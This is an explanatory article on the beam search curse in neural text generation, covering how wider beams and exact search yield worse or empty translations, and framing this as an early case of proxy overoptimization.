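# The beam search curse in neural text generation as an early case of proxy overoptimization

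## How text generators are trained and searched

The beam search curse is a drop in the quality of machine-generated text that occurs when a program searches harder for the most probable text under its model. Researchers encountered it in neural machine translation, where a neural network assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence and the program is supposed to output the most probable one. Finding that translation exactly takes too long, so programs use beam search, an approximate method that builds the output from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of candidates, called the beam width, at each step. A wider beam generally finds more probable translations, but in 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that translation quality falls once the beam grows past a modest width. The name for the effect appears in the title of *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*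 (2018).

The beam search curse is an early and unusually clear example of a problem that also occurs outside translation. A computer can search for the most probable translation, but people want a good one, and quality rises with probability only up to a point. Researchers later studied the same pattern with reward models, which are networks trained to predict human approval.

### Tokens, the end token and likelihood

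Text generators work on tokens, which can be words or single characters but are usually pieces of words. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes byte pair encoding, the common way of choosing the pieces. A program starts with individual characters, joins the two units that occur together most often in the training text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, often around 32,000. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several.

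The vocabulary includes an end token, which has no written form and marks the output as finished. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built one of the first translation systems that consisted of a neural network alone. They required every sentence to end with this token so that the model could define probabilities over outputs of any length. In the standard model, the length of a translation depends on how probable the end token is at each position, including the first, and no separate component sets it. An empty output, which consists of the end token alone and appears blank to the user, is therefore valid.

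The probability of a whole output is a product of probabilities for single tokens. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, works through "she went home", which has four factors rather than three: the probability of "she" at the start, of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of the end token after "she went home". In translation each factor also depends on the source sentence. If x is the source and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output, with the end token last, the chain rule of probability gives

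log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The left side is the log-likelihood of the output. Neubig explains that programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

Every added token lowers this sum, because the logarithm of a probability below one is negative. A finished translation therefore always scores lower than its own first half. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, note that the decrease is strict because the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities never yields exactly 1.

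### Training on one next token at a time

The training data are pairs of sentences, each made up of a source sentence and a translation written by a person. Sutskever and colleagues used 12 million such pairs for English and French. For each pair, the network computes the probability of the correct next token at every position, given the source and the human translator's earlier tokens. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to raise those probabilities. For "Guten Morgen" with the reference translation "good morning", these are the probabilities of "good" as the first token, "morning" after "good", and the end token after "good morning".

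Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. By the chain rule, this sum equals the negative log-likelihood of the whole reference. People often describe the loss only in terms of single tokens, so Stahlberg stresses that lowering it means raising the likelihood of the complete training translations. This is why the method is called maximum-likelihood training.

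Still, the loss has no term for outputs that are wrong as a whole. Training lowers the probability of the empty output only by raising the probability of the reference's first token, which competes for the same position. Stahlberg also reports two criticisms of this kind of training from Ranzato and colleagues. First, the earlier tokens always come from a human translation during training, but when the model translates a new sentence, it must continue from its own earlier choices, including its mistakes. Second, the loss is not based on the scores that researchers later use to evaluate translations.

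### How researchers score the output

The most common of those scores in this literature is BLEU, which compares a translation with one or more human references. It measures the share of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference, combines the four shares, and applies a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE is a similar family of scores for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

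Word overlap is a crude test, since a good translation may use different words from the reference. A neural metric such as COMET instead uses a trained model to predict how people would rate a translation. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, note that the newer metrics agree better with human judgments, but that those judgments are sometimes inconsistent, especially when they come from crowdworkers.

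All of these scores are proxies for quality, so a higher score does not always mean a better text for the reader. Stahlberg's survey notes that when Google's researchers refined a translation system with reinforcement learning, they raised its BLEU score but not its human ratings. A drop of about one BLEU point should be read with the same caution. An empty output is a clear failure, because it scores zero on BLEU and is useless to anyone who wanted a translation.

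### Decoding as a search for the mode

Training produces a model that can assign a probability to a given translation. To produce a translation, a program has to solve the decoding problem, which usually means finding the output y with the highest probability P(y | x) given the input x. That output is the mode of the model's distribution, and searching for it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, remark that the term was inherited from classifiers and doesn't fit here, since no prior over translations is involved, but it is widely used.

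Trying every possible output is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, sequences of 20 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this method slightly overcounts, because nothing can follow an end token, but the corrected number is still far too large to search exhaustively.

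Beam search gets round the problem by throwing almost everything away. In the version that Stahlberg and Byrne set out, the steps are these:

1. Start with one partial output that contains no tokens and has a log-likelihood of 0.
2. Extend each unfinished output in the beam with every token in the vocabulary, the end token included, and add that token's log-probability to the score. Carry finished outputs over unchanged.
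3. Rank the results and keep only the best B, where B is the beam width. This is pruning, and a pruned output never comes back.
4. If the top-ranked output ends with the end token, stop and return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Beam search with a width of 5 ranks at most 160,000 candidates at each step, so a 20-token sentence needs about 3 million scores instead of 10⁹⁰. With a width of 1, the method is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

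Pruning is risky because the program ranks partial outputs by their score so far and ignores how well they can continue. Stahlberg describes the result as a garden path, where an opening that looks best at first may lead only to improbable continuations after the program has already discarded a better one. A wider beam reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Beam search usually finds an output at least as probable as the greedy one, but even that isn't guaranteed.

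In early results, wider beams produced better translations, and most of the gain came from the first few candidates. Sutskever and colleagues combined the predictions of five networks to translate English into French, and scored 33.00 BLEU at width 1, 34.50 at width 2 and 34.81 at width 12. Huang, Zhao and Ma (2018) reported in *When to Finish?* that a standard decoder's score on Chinese to English rose from 29.2 BLEU at width 1 to 33.2 at width 5. They scored against four references per sentence, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

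### A worked example

The curse appears even in an invented model with a tiny vocabulary. The model translates the German greeting "Guten Morgen". For the first token, it gives "good" a probability of 0.40, "hello" 0.35 and the end token 0.25. After "good", it gives "morning" a probability of 0.6 and "day" 0.4. After "hello", it gives "there" 0.65 and "all" 0.35. After two words, it gives the end token 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to longer outputs, which do not affect this example.

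The complete outputs have these probabilities: the empty output 0.25, "good morning" 0.40 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216, "hello there" about 0.205, "good day" 0.144, and "hello all" about 0.110. The table traces the beam at three widths.

| Beam width | Kept after step 1 | Kept after step 2 | Output returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good (0.40) | good morning (0.24) | "good morning", 0.216 |
| 2 | good (0.40), hello (0.35) | good morning (0.24), hello there (0.2275) | "good morning", 0.216 |
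| 3 | good (0.40), hello (0.35), empty output (0.25) | empty output (0.25), good morning (0.24), hello there (0.2275) | empty output, 0.25 |

The end token is only the third most probable first token, so at widths 1 and 2 the program prunes the empty output at the first step. At width 3 the empty output survives that step, although "good" and "hello" both score higher. Each token added to those two outputs lowers their probability, while the empty output is already finished and stays at 0.25. After the next step it has the highest score, and the search ends.

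All three rows use the same model. The search at width 3 was better at maximizing probability than the other two, but the output it found is useless.

### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the search fails to find the mode. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. In the example, beam search makes a search error at widths 1 and 2 because it returns a correct translation with probability 0.216 and misses the blank output, which has probability 0.25. The model error is present at every width, since the model always gives the blank the higher probability, but at widths 1 and 2 the search error keeps it from affecting the output.

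*Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) uses the distinction to judge where to direct research. If pruning causes many errors, a better search algorithm is promising, and if it causes few, researchers should work on the model. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that removing a search error does no harm. Wu (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, describes the newer understanding that the search errors of approximate methods conceal large flaws in the model. Stahlberg and Byrne had already shown this with exact search, which is guaranteed to find the mode. They found that a real translation model often ranks the empty output first.

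In his survey, Stahlberg compares relying on a narrow beam to "fighting fire with fire". The best width produces just enough search errors to offset the model's own errors. Developers have to tune it for each architecture, training method and language pair.

### Stopping rules, and what a beam width means

The rule in step 4 above is sound for plain likelihood. If the best item in the beam is finished, the other items score no higher, and their scores cannot rise as they get longer. Huang and colleagues applied this reasoning to a slightly different rule, under which the program keeps the best finished output found so far and stops once the top item in the beam scores no better. They proved that the program then returns the most probable output that a beam of the given width could have reached.

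Huang and colleagues describe the default decoder of OpenNMT, a widely used translation toolkit, as stopping when the top item is finished but keeping no record of outputs that finished earlier at a lower rank. Run on the "Guten Morgen" model at width 3, such a decoder would drop the empty output after the first step and return "good morning", so the user would benefit from the oversight. But the oversight also weakens the search. In their experiments, the default decoder's log-likelihoods hardly rose beyond a width of 10, while those from their own method kept rising.

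Kasai and colleagues point out that two popular software libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq, use a different version of beam search from the one in the numbered steps. They take finished outputs off the beam, collect them, and stop when the collection is as large as the beam width. The width then controls both how many candidates the search carries and how long it runs. On XSUM, a dataset of news article summaries, the library version scored 34.4 on ROUGE-L, greedy search scored 34.3, and the version in the numbered steps scored 33.1. For translation from English to Polish, the version in the numbered steps did better than the library version, with a COMET score of 52.7 against 52.1. A width of 10 may therefore mean different amounts of search in different papers, which is a reason to trust a trend within one experiment over a comparison between two.

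Many systems also change the score itself. Length normalization divides each output's log-likelihood by its length. In the example, counting the end token, this leaves the empty output at −1.39 but raises "good morning" from −1.53 to −0.51, so the greeting ranks first again. However, a normalized score can rise as an output grows, so, as *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* explains, a better output may still appear after a finished one reaches the top of the beam.

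### Likelihood as a proxy for quality

A proxy objective is a measurable score that people optimize in place of the quality they want. Overoptimization means pushing that score past the point where true quality begins to fall. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A trained translation model estimates roughly how often the translators behind its training data would write an exact sequence of tokens for a given source. Nobody designed this likelihood to grade translations, but it is informative about quality because translators mostly write good translations and nonsense is rare in the data. Likelihood becomes a proxy for quality when a decoder uses it as a grade and returns the output with the highest value. Roughly speaking, the beam width sets how strongly the decoder optimizes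 this proxy, while the model stays fixed.

The proxy can fail in two ways. The estimate may be wrong, as in the "Guten Morgen" example, where no translator would answer a greeting with a blank one time in four. Or it may be close to right but still a poor guide, because a sentence usually has many good translations that share the probability. Suppose a model gives the empty output a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among 1,000 good translations. Each good translation gets 0.000999, so the empty output is the mode, even though the model is wrong only once in a thousand draws.

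Eikema and Aziz think something like the second case explains much of the trouble. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models they had trained, choosing each token according to its probability instead of searching for the most probable translation. On sentences held out from the training data, the distinct translations they drew covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. Because the probability is spread so thinly, the most probable output is a poor guide to the rest. The empty output was often the mode in other work but was rare among their samples. They conclude that the curse is stronger evidence against searching for the mode than against the models or their training.

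This disagreement about blame affects what a fix should look like. It makes less difference to whether likelihood is a proxy, because on either account the decoder maximizes likelihood and the user wants something else. How closely the two agree varies. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) compares likelihood with task-specific measures of usefulness, both for final outputs and for the top five candidates in the beam. Likelihood strongly predicted usefulness in some settings, but in others the correlation for final outputs collapsed. Eikema and Aziz cite work on open-ended text in which, among texts of the same length, people's ratings rose with likelihood up to a certain value and then fell, so a preference for short outputs cannot fully explain the mismatch.

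## Experiments that widened the beam

To measure how a wider beam affects output quality, researchers run one trained model on the same test sentences at several beam widths and score each set of outputs. Because the model is the same each time, any difference in the scores comes from the search. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023. They used models far smaller than today's large language models, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer systems.

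### First reports

Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) at Google Brain published one of the early sweeps of beam width in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, which compared many designs for translation networks. They used a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence one token at a time. They trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, repeated the training four times from different random starting points, and averaged the BLEU scores.

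| Beam width | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean BLEU | 20.66 | 21.55 | 21.60 | 21.57 | 21.47 | 21.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A beam width of 3 gives almost all of the benefit. The score drops by half a point between widths 5 and 100, about half of what beam search had gained over greedy search. That drop is small given a standard deviation of 0.3, but a network that trains badly probably scores lower at every width, so the standard deviation likely understates how reliable the comparison between widths is. On its own, this result would be modest evidence that widening the beam lowers the score.

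Britz and colleagues note that Zhaopeng Tu and colleagues had already found in 2017 that very large beams did worse than smaller ones, even with a length penalty, which offsets the advantage of short outputs. Britz and colleagues also tried a length penalty, and it raised their score at width 10 from 21.57 to as much as 21.80. They did not report a score with the penalty at width 100, so their table does not show whether it would have prevented the decline.

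*Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (Borgeaud and Emerson, 2019) describes a similar result in image captioning, where a network writes a short description of a photograph. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues found in 2017 that wider beams made captions worse and less varied. They blamed overfitting, meaning that the model had learned its training examples too closely, and recommended small beams to counter it.

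### Eight language pairs

Koehn and Knowles (2017) made the problem widely known in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, which listed beam search as the sixth challenge. They took translation systems that the University of Edinburgh had built for a 2016 research competition, covering eight language pairs, and ran each at a range of beam widths. In almost every case, translations got worse once the beam passed the best width, which was 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian.

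They then repeated the sweep with length normalization. This raised the best score in five of the eight pairs and increased the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all of them. Quality still fell at wider beams, but less sharply than without normalization.

Koehn and Knowles identify shorter translations as the main cause of the decline under wider beams. Part of the drop in BLEU comes from its brevity penalty, which depends only on length. If a set of translations is 10% shorter than the references, the penalty alone removes about 10.5% of the score. A falling BLEU curve could therefore exaggerate the harm to a reader. But shorter translations often omit content, and COMET scores also declined in later experiments.

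Older phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble a translation from short phrases they have seen translated before, also use a beam. Koehn and Knowles explain that a larger beam in these systems typically improved both the model score and the BLEU score, with diminishing returns. They offer this as general experience with statistical systems, and their own sweep covers only neural ones. Still, the contrast makes it hard to blame beam search itself. A more thorough search had been useful for years, and it became harmful when researchers applied it to a different score.

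One plausible reason is that a phrase-based system finishes a translation only after it has accounted for every source word, whereas a neural model can produce the end token at any position. Another comparison in the same paper fits this explanation. Koehn and Knowles compared neural and statistical German-to-English systems with the same BLEU score, 34.5, and estimated how many source words each had left out. Of 64,379 words, the neural system dropped 3,769 and the statistical system 2,274.

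### Translation, summaries and captions

In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) asked whether the decline was limited to translation. They ran the same kind of sweep on translation, summarization and captioning, with beam widths up to 250. The summarization data came from Gigaword, a collection of news text, and the captioning data from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. They scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the reference, and translations and captions with BLEU.

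| Task | Width 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| English to French | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarization | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Captioning | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

In every row, the score rises and then falls as the beam widens, but the pattern varies a good deal. For English to French, the widest beam scores 5.8 points below the best one and 5.1 points below greedy search. The summarization score falls only one point from its peak. The captioning score loses most of its gain by width 25 and then levels off just above the greedy score.

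The size of the decline also varies between studies of the same language pair. From the best width to width 100, English to German lost 0.5 BLEU in the experiment by Britz and colleagues and 3.0 in the one by Cohen and Beck. Borgeaud and Emerson used a Transformer, the design that replaced recurrent networks, and their score fell by 4.8 points, from 25.36 at width 4 to 20.56 at width 100. With length normalization it still fell from 25.59 to 21.78. These studies differ in their models, test sentences and decoding software, so there is no standard figure for the loss at width 100. Some of the variation may come from the training data, since *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, by Ott, Auli and colleagues, traced part of the decline to source sentences copied into the data untranslated.

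The captioning experiment by Borgeaud and Emerson suggests that the curse is not only about length. BLEU fell from 27.16 at width 10 to 26.31 at width 100, but the average caption barely changed, from 9.18 words to 9.11. Length normalization raised the average at width 100 to 10.43 words, close to the human average of 10.59, but BLEU dropped further, to 24.72.

The captions did become more repetitive, as Vinyals and colleagues had seen. Over a validation set of 40,504 images, the number of distinct captions dropped from 9,208 at width 2 to 5,488 at width 10 and 4,150 at width 100. But repetition alone can't explain the lower scores, because BLEU improved slightly between widths 2 and 10, where most of the drop occurred.

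A second summarization study, *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (Ma, Lan and colleagues, 2020), used BART and PEGASUS, two networks trained on large amounts of general text before being trained to summarize. The average ROUGE score of ordinary beam search summaries fell sharply as the beam grew.

In the same paper, Ma and colleagues added a second score that rewards a summary for drawing on each part of the source to the right degree. A separate model normally has to predict that degree. In one test, they instead computed it from the human reference summary, which also provided the correct length. With this extra information, ROUGE rose as the beam widened. No practical system can do this, because it requires having the reference summary in advance, but the test separates the effect of the search from that of the score. Searching more helped once the score contained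 better information about the summary people wanted.

### Improbable openings

Cohen and Beck also examined what a wide beam finds that a narrow one misses. They borrowed the notion of a search discrepancy from older work on search algorithms. A discrepancy is a position where the output contains a token other than the one the model considers most probable there. Greedy search never produces one. The size of a discrepancy is the difference between two log-probabilities:

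gap at position t = log P(most probable token) − log P(chosen token)

Both probabilities depend on the source and on the tokens already chosen. In an example from Cohen and Beck, a French output begins with "comment", and the leading candidates for the next token are "vas" with a log-probability of −0.69, "est" with −0.92 and "venu" with −2.99. Choosing "vas" is not a discrepancy, because it is the most probable token. Choosing "est" gives a gap of 0.23, and choosing "venu" gives a gap of 2.30, which means the model assigns "vas" about ten times the probability of "venu".

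At width 5, 386 of the English to German translations began with a token that greedy search would not have chosen. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation, 169 scored worse and the rest scored the same. Wider beams produced more of these early discrepancies, mostly in translations that had become worse. The additional discrepancies also had larger gaps in log-probability between the most likely token and the one chosen.

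An output with an improbable beginning can have a higher total probability than one with a likely beginning. Suppose one translation opens with a token of probability 0.5, followed by 14 tokens of probability 0.7 each, for a total of about 0.0034. Another opens with a token of probability 0.02, followed by 14 tokens of probability 0.99 each, for a total of about 0.017, or five times as much. Only a wide beam keeps the second translation long enough for its probability to overtake the first's.

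Good translations tend to be at a disadvantage in this comparison because a sensible opening has many good continuations that share the probability. Borgeaud and Emerson compare this to vote splitting, where similar candidates take votes from each other and a less popular rival wins. A strange opening may leave only one likely continuation. For instance, if a network starts to copy the source sentence, the next word is easy to predict. Cohen and Beck argue that their account covers both these copies and the stock captions that Vinyals and colleagues had noticed.

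They remedy this by forbidding large discrepancies. One version discards any token whose gap exceeds a fixed cap, which they tune on held-out data. Another discards any token that ranks too low among the candidates for its position. In the "Guten Morgen" model from the introduction, the first-token gap is 0.13 for "hello" and 0.47 for the end token. A cap of 0.3 would keep "hello" and rule out the empty output, so beam search would return "good morning" even at width 3.

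Capping discrepancies removed the decline in their experiments. They treat this as confirmation that large discrepancies cause the decline, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. With a cap of zero, beam search becomes greedy search at every width, so its score cannot decline as the beam widens. Any sufficiently strict cap therefore removes the decline, whether or not discrepancies cause it. A useful cap also has to preserve the gain from a moderate beam. The evidence on first tokens is more persuasive because it comes from unrestricted beam search. Either way, the cap works by stopping the search from reaching outputs to which the model assigns higher probability.

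### Which sentences get worse

An average score can fall because every translation gets slightly worse or because a few get much worse. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, He, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined individual sentences to see which happens as the beam widens. They trained Transformers of two sizes to translate between English and German in both directions, and compared beam widths of 5 and 100 on 3,004 news sentences.

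The larger model lost quality in both directions. From English to German, its BLEU score fell from 28.9 to 27.4 and its COMET score from 0.498 to 0.426, so BLEU's brevity penalty does not fully explain the decline. The smaller model translated German to English equally well at both widths, scoring 33.5 BLEU each time and 0.520 and 0.521 COMET, so the curse, though common, does not affect every system at a beam of 100.

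For the larger model, about two-thirds of the sentences had the same BLEU score at both widths. From English to German, 530 sentences got worse and 506 got better. From German to English, 513 got worse and 515 got better. The overall German-to-English BLEU score still fell from 33.8 to 33.2, so the losses must have been larger than the gains.

He and colleagues then compared the change in each sentence's BLEU score with the change in its log-likelihood. When the wide beam found a slightly more probable output, quality was about as likely to rise as to fall, but when the output was much more probable, quality tended to fall. Quality therefore suffered most in the sentences where the proxy objective, log-likelihood, improved most. They suggest identifying these sentences and using a narrow beam only for them.

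Widening the beam made a larger share of translations worse on unfamiliar text. He et al. also tested the models on 1,267 sentences from medical documents, which differed from the training data. At width 100, 486 English-to-German translations got worse and 347 got better. From German to English, 346 got worse and 275 got better. He et al. call this consistent with the news results, but the share of English-to-German translations that got worse rose from about 18% on news to 38% on medical text. The claim that the curse affects only a small minority of sentences holds best for text that resembles the training data.

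He and colleagues tested whether the problem shrinks as a model improves. They saved the larger model every 10,000 training steps, up to 300,000, and compared the two widths each time. They found no strong link between the model's accuracy at predicting the next token and the size of the BLEU decline.

They did find a link between model accuracy and the benefit of a wider beam when they used the reference to pick the best candidate in each beam. A list of 100 candidates tends to contain something better than a list of 5, but this advantage grew as the model became more accurate. The wide beam was finding better translations, yet the decoder did not select them because another candidate had a higher likelihood. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the study that likelihood is a poor criterion for choosing the final translation.

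Even a very accurate model can assign a human translation a far lower probability than a nearly identical alternative. He and colleagues trained models without the usual safeguards against memorization, until the models correctly predicted more than 95% of the tokens in the training data. For one sentence from that data, beam search returned the reference with a single word changed, "the economic situation of the countries concerned" instead of "in the countries concerned". The model assigned this version about 90 times the probability of the reference. Both are acceptable English and the difference in meaning is negligible, so the change does little harm to a reader.

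Even a beam of 250 may miss the model's most probable output, and finding that output with certainty requires exact search. These experiments therefore cannot rule out that the most probable output is an excellent translation and that quality would eventually recover with wider beams. Widening the beam also shortens translations, allows stranger openings and increases copying, often all at once, so a falling score does not show which of these changes is responsible.

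## Exact search and the empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the model's most probable translation of every sentence in a test set. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty.

### An earlier estimate

Two years earlier, researchers thought that search errors were rare. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Jan Niehues and three colleagues had no way to find the mode, so they compared a single model with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several saved versions of a model. Beam search produced 50 candidate translations from each system, and the single model then scored both lists. If the single model gave a candidate from the ensemble's list a higher probability than anything on its own list, its search must have missed that candidate. On German telephone conversations translated into English, this happened in only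 2.5% of cases.

This method can detect a missed output only if the other system's beam search found it. Both searches discard candidates in the same way, so they can easily miss the same ones, including the empty output. The 2.5% is therefore a minimum, and the true rate of search errors could be far higher.

### How exact search works

Exact search doesn't have to try every possible output, because each added token lowers the log-likelihood. If a partial output scores below some complete output, all of its continuations will too, so the program can discard them without examining them.

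The program needs a complete output to compare against from the start. Stahlberg and Byrne run ordinary beam search first and use the score of its output as a lower bound, since the mode must score at least as high. They then use depth-first search, which extends one partial output as far as it can before going back to try alternatives. The steps are these:

1. Start with no tokens, a log-likelihood of 0 and the bound from beam search.
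2. Run the network to get the probability of each possible next token. Consider these tokens one at a time, beginning with the end token.
3. Add the token's log-probability to the score. If the total falls below the bound, discard that extension.
4. If the extension survives and the token is the end token, the output is complete. If it beats the bound, record it and raise the bound to its score.
5. If the extension survives and the token is an ordinary one, go to step 2 with the longer partial output. When it has no extensions left to try, return to the previous partial output.
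6. When nothing remains to extend, return the best complete output, which is the mode.

In the "Guten Morgen" model from the introduction, greedy search supplies the starting output, "good morning", with a probability of 0.216. The program tries the end token first and finds the empty output, whose probability of 0.25 becomes the new bound. "Good" is above the bound at 0.40, but "good morning" drops to 0.24 and "good day" to 0.16, so the program discards both. "Hello" is also above the bound at 0.35, but both of its continuations fall below 0.25. The search ends after three runs of the network.

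If the program tried the end token last, the bound would stay at 0.216 while the program worked through the other words. It would also have to run the network after "good morning" and "hello there", for a total of five runs. The order affects the running time but not the output.

Exact search is not guaranteed to finish quickly. In the worst case, the program finds complete outputs in order from least to most probable and the bound never helps, but in practice the bound usually helps a great deal. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found the mode of about half their sentences within 1,000 runs of the network, although some sentences needed 100,000 or more. Wu, Jianhao Yan and two colleagues timed the method on 100 sentences. Beam search took 453 seconds, while Stahlberg and Byrne's program took 8,064,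 or about 80 seconds per sentence, which is fast enough for research but too slow for a translation service.

The search is this fast partly because the model wrongly gives the empty output a high probability, which provides a high bound almost immediately. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded very short outputs, the bounds were lower and some sentences took more than a day to search.

### Results for English to German

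Stahlberg and Byrne tested a standard "base" Transformer on 2,169 English news sentences with German reference translations. The length ratio in the table is the length of the outputs relative to that of the references.

| Search | Empty outputs | Search errors | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0% | 73.6% | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam width 10 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 51.8% | 0.0% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

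The length ratio of 0.06 is hard to reconcile with a BLEU score of 2.1. If the outputs were only 6% as long as the references, BLEU's brevity penalty would reduce the score to practically zero. The true ratio was probably higher, but the blank outputs are a failure either way.

A beam width of 100 still missed the mode for 53.6% of the sentences, although it took ten times as long as a width of 10. Most of beam search's errors were on sentences whose mode was empty. Greedy search and the beam of 10 returned practically no empty outputs, so both must have missed the mode on nearly all of these sentences. At width 10, this accounts for 51.8 of the 57.7 percentage points, or about nine in ten errors. The remaining 5.9 points are about one in eight of the sentences with a non-empty mode. The same calculation gives 45% for greedy search. Beam search was therefore fairly good at finding the mode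 when the mode contained any text.

Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the test on three systems they had built for a 2018 translation competition: a recurrent network, a larger Transformer, and SliceNet, which processes text in short overlapping windows.

| Model | Empty outputs with exact search | Search errors at width 10 | BLEU at width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |
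| SliceNet | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
| Recurrent network | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
| Transformer, base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |

The problem occurs in all four designs, so it isn't specific to the Transformer. The larger Transformer has the lowest rate of empty outputs, but Stahlberg and Byrne had also optimized it heavily for the competition, so its size may not be the reason. A better BLEU score doesn't guarantee a lower rate, since the base Transformer scores higher than SliceNet and the recurrent network but returns more empty outputs.

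The mode was more often empty for longer source sentences, and almost always empty for those of more than 40 tokens. The overall figure of 51.8% therefore depends on the sentence lengths in the test set, and a set of short sentences would probably give a lower figure.

Later experiments confirmed that exact search damages translations, though less severely. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, compared exact search with a beam of 4 for translation to and from English, paired with German, Finnish and Lithuanian. Exact search reduced the BLEU score from 39.6 to 23.7 for German to English, and from 39.4 to 15.6 for English to German. Across all six directions, it reduced the score by about 40% to 60%. In the related study of four directions by Stahlberg and colleagues, even a beam of 500 failed to find the model's most probable translation for more than 20% of sentences in every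 direction.

### Exact search with a fixed length

To test whether the blank was an isolated fault caused by something unusual about the end token in first position, Stahlberg and Byrne required every output to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. Many of the new outputs were only 30% to 50% as long as the source, so the model also gives too much probability to translations that are too short but not empty. The blank was therefore not an isolated fault, and banning it would not solve the problem.

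The length requirement slowed the search so much that Stahlberg and Byrne could complete this test on only 73.0% of the sentences. They ran further tests on 48.3% of the full set, about 1,050 sentences. These are probably shorter and easier than average, because beam search with a width of 10 scores 37.0 BLEU on them and 30.3 on the full set.

| Search on the 48.3% subset | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
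| Beam width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Beam width 30 | 36.7 | 0.98 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, at the length of the width-10 output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the length of the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam width 10, length-normalized | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Beam width 30, length-normalized | 36.3 | 1.04 |
| Exact, length-normalized | 36.4 | 1.03 |

When exact search had to produce a translation of the same length as the beam search output, it scored the same 37.0 BLEU. The search errors that beam search makes within a given length therefore lowered BLEU little or not at all on these sentences. Maximizing likelihood exactly is also not always harmful, since it lowered the score by almost ten points on the same sentences when the length was unconstrained but not when it was fixed.

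Forcing the translation to be the same length as the human reference raised the score to 37.9. A working translation system has no reference to take the length from, but the gain suggests that better information about length would help even beam search.

Length normalization gives a practical system some control over length, but normalized scores can rise, so the program can no longer discard a partial output just because its current score is low. Stahlberg and Byrne solve this by keeping a separate bound for each possible length. If beam search returned an output of length L, the starting bound for length k is

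bound for length k = (k + 1) × log P(beam search output) / (L + 1)

The bound for length k is the total log-likelihood at which an output of that length would match the beam search output's average score per token. The added 1 prevents division by zero for an empty output. The program can discard a partial output only if its log-likelihood falls below the bound for every length it could still reach. The search covers lengths up to 1.2 times the source length.

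With length normalization, exact search returned translations of roughly the right length and scored 36.4 BLEU. Stahlberg and Byrne stress that this is below the 37.0 of plain beam search, and conclude that normalization corrects the length without fixing the model. The gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. Normalized beam search already scores 36.3 at width 10, so the loss comes from normalization rather than from searching harder. The gap is also small, at 0.6 BLEU on about 1,050 sentences.

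On this subset, normalization removes the beam search curse, since the score stays level from width 10 to exact search. Koehn and Knowles, and Borgeaud and Emerson, found that scores still fell at wide beams with normalization, but they used different models and complete test sets. The subset leaves out the sentences that took too long to search, which are probably the long ones where the curse is most severe.

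### The ten most probable outputs

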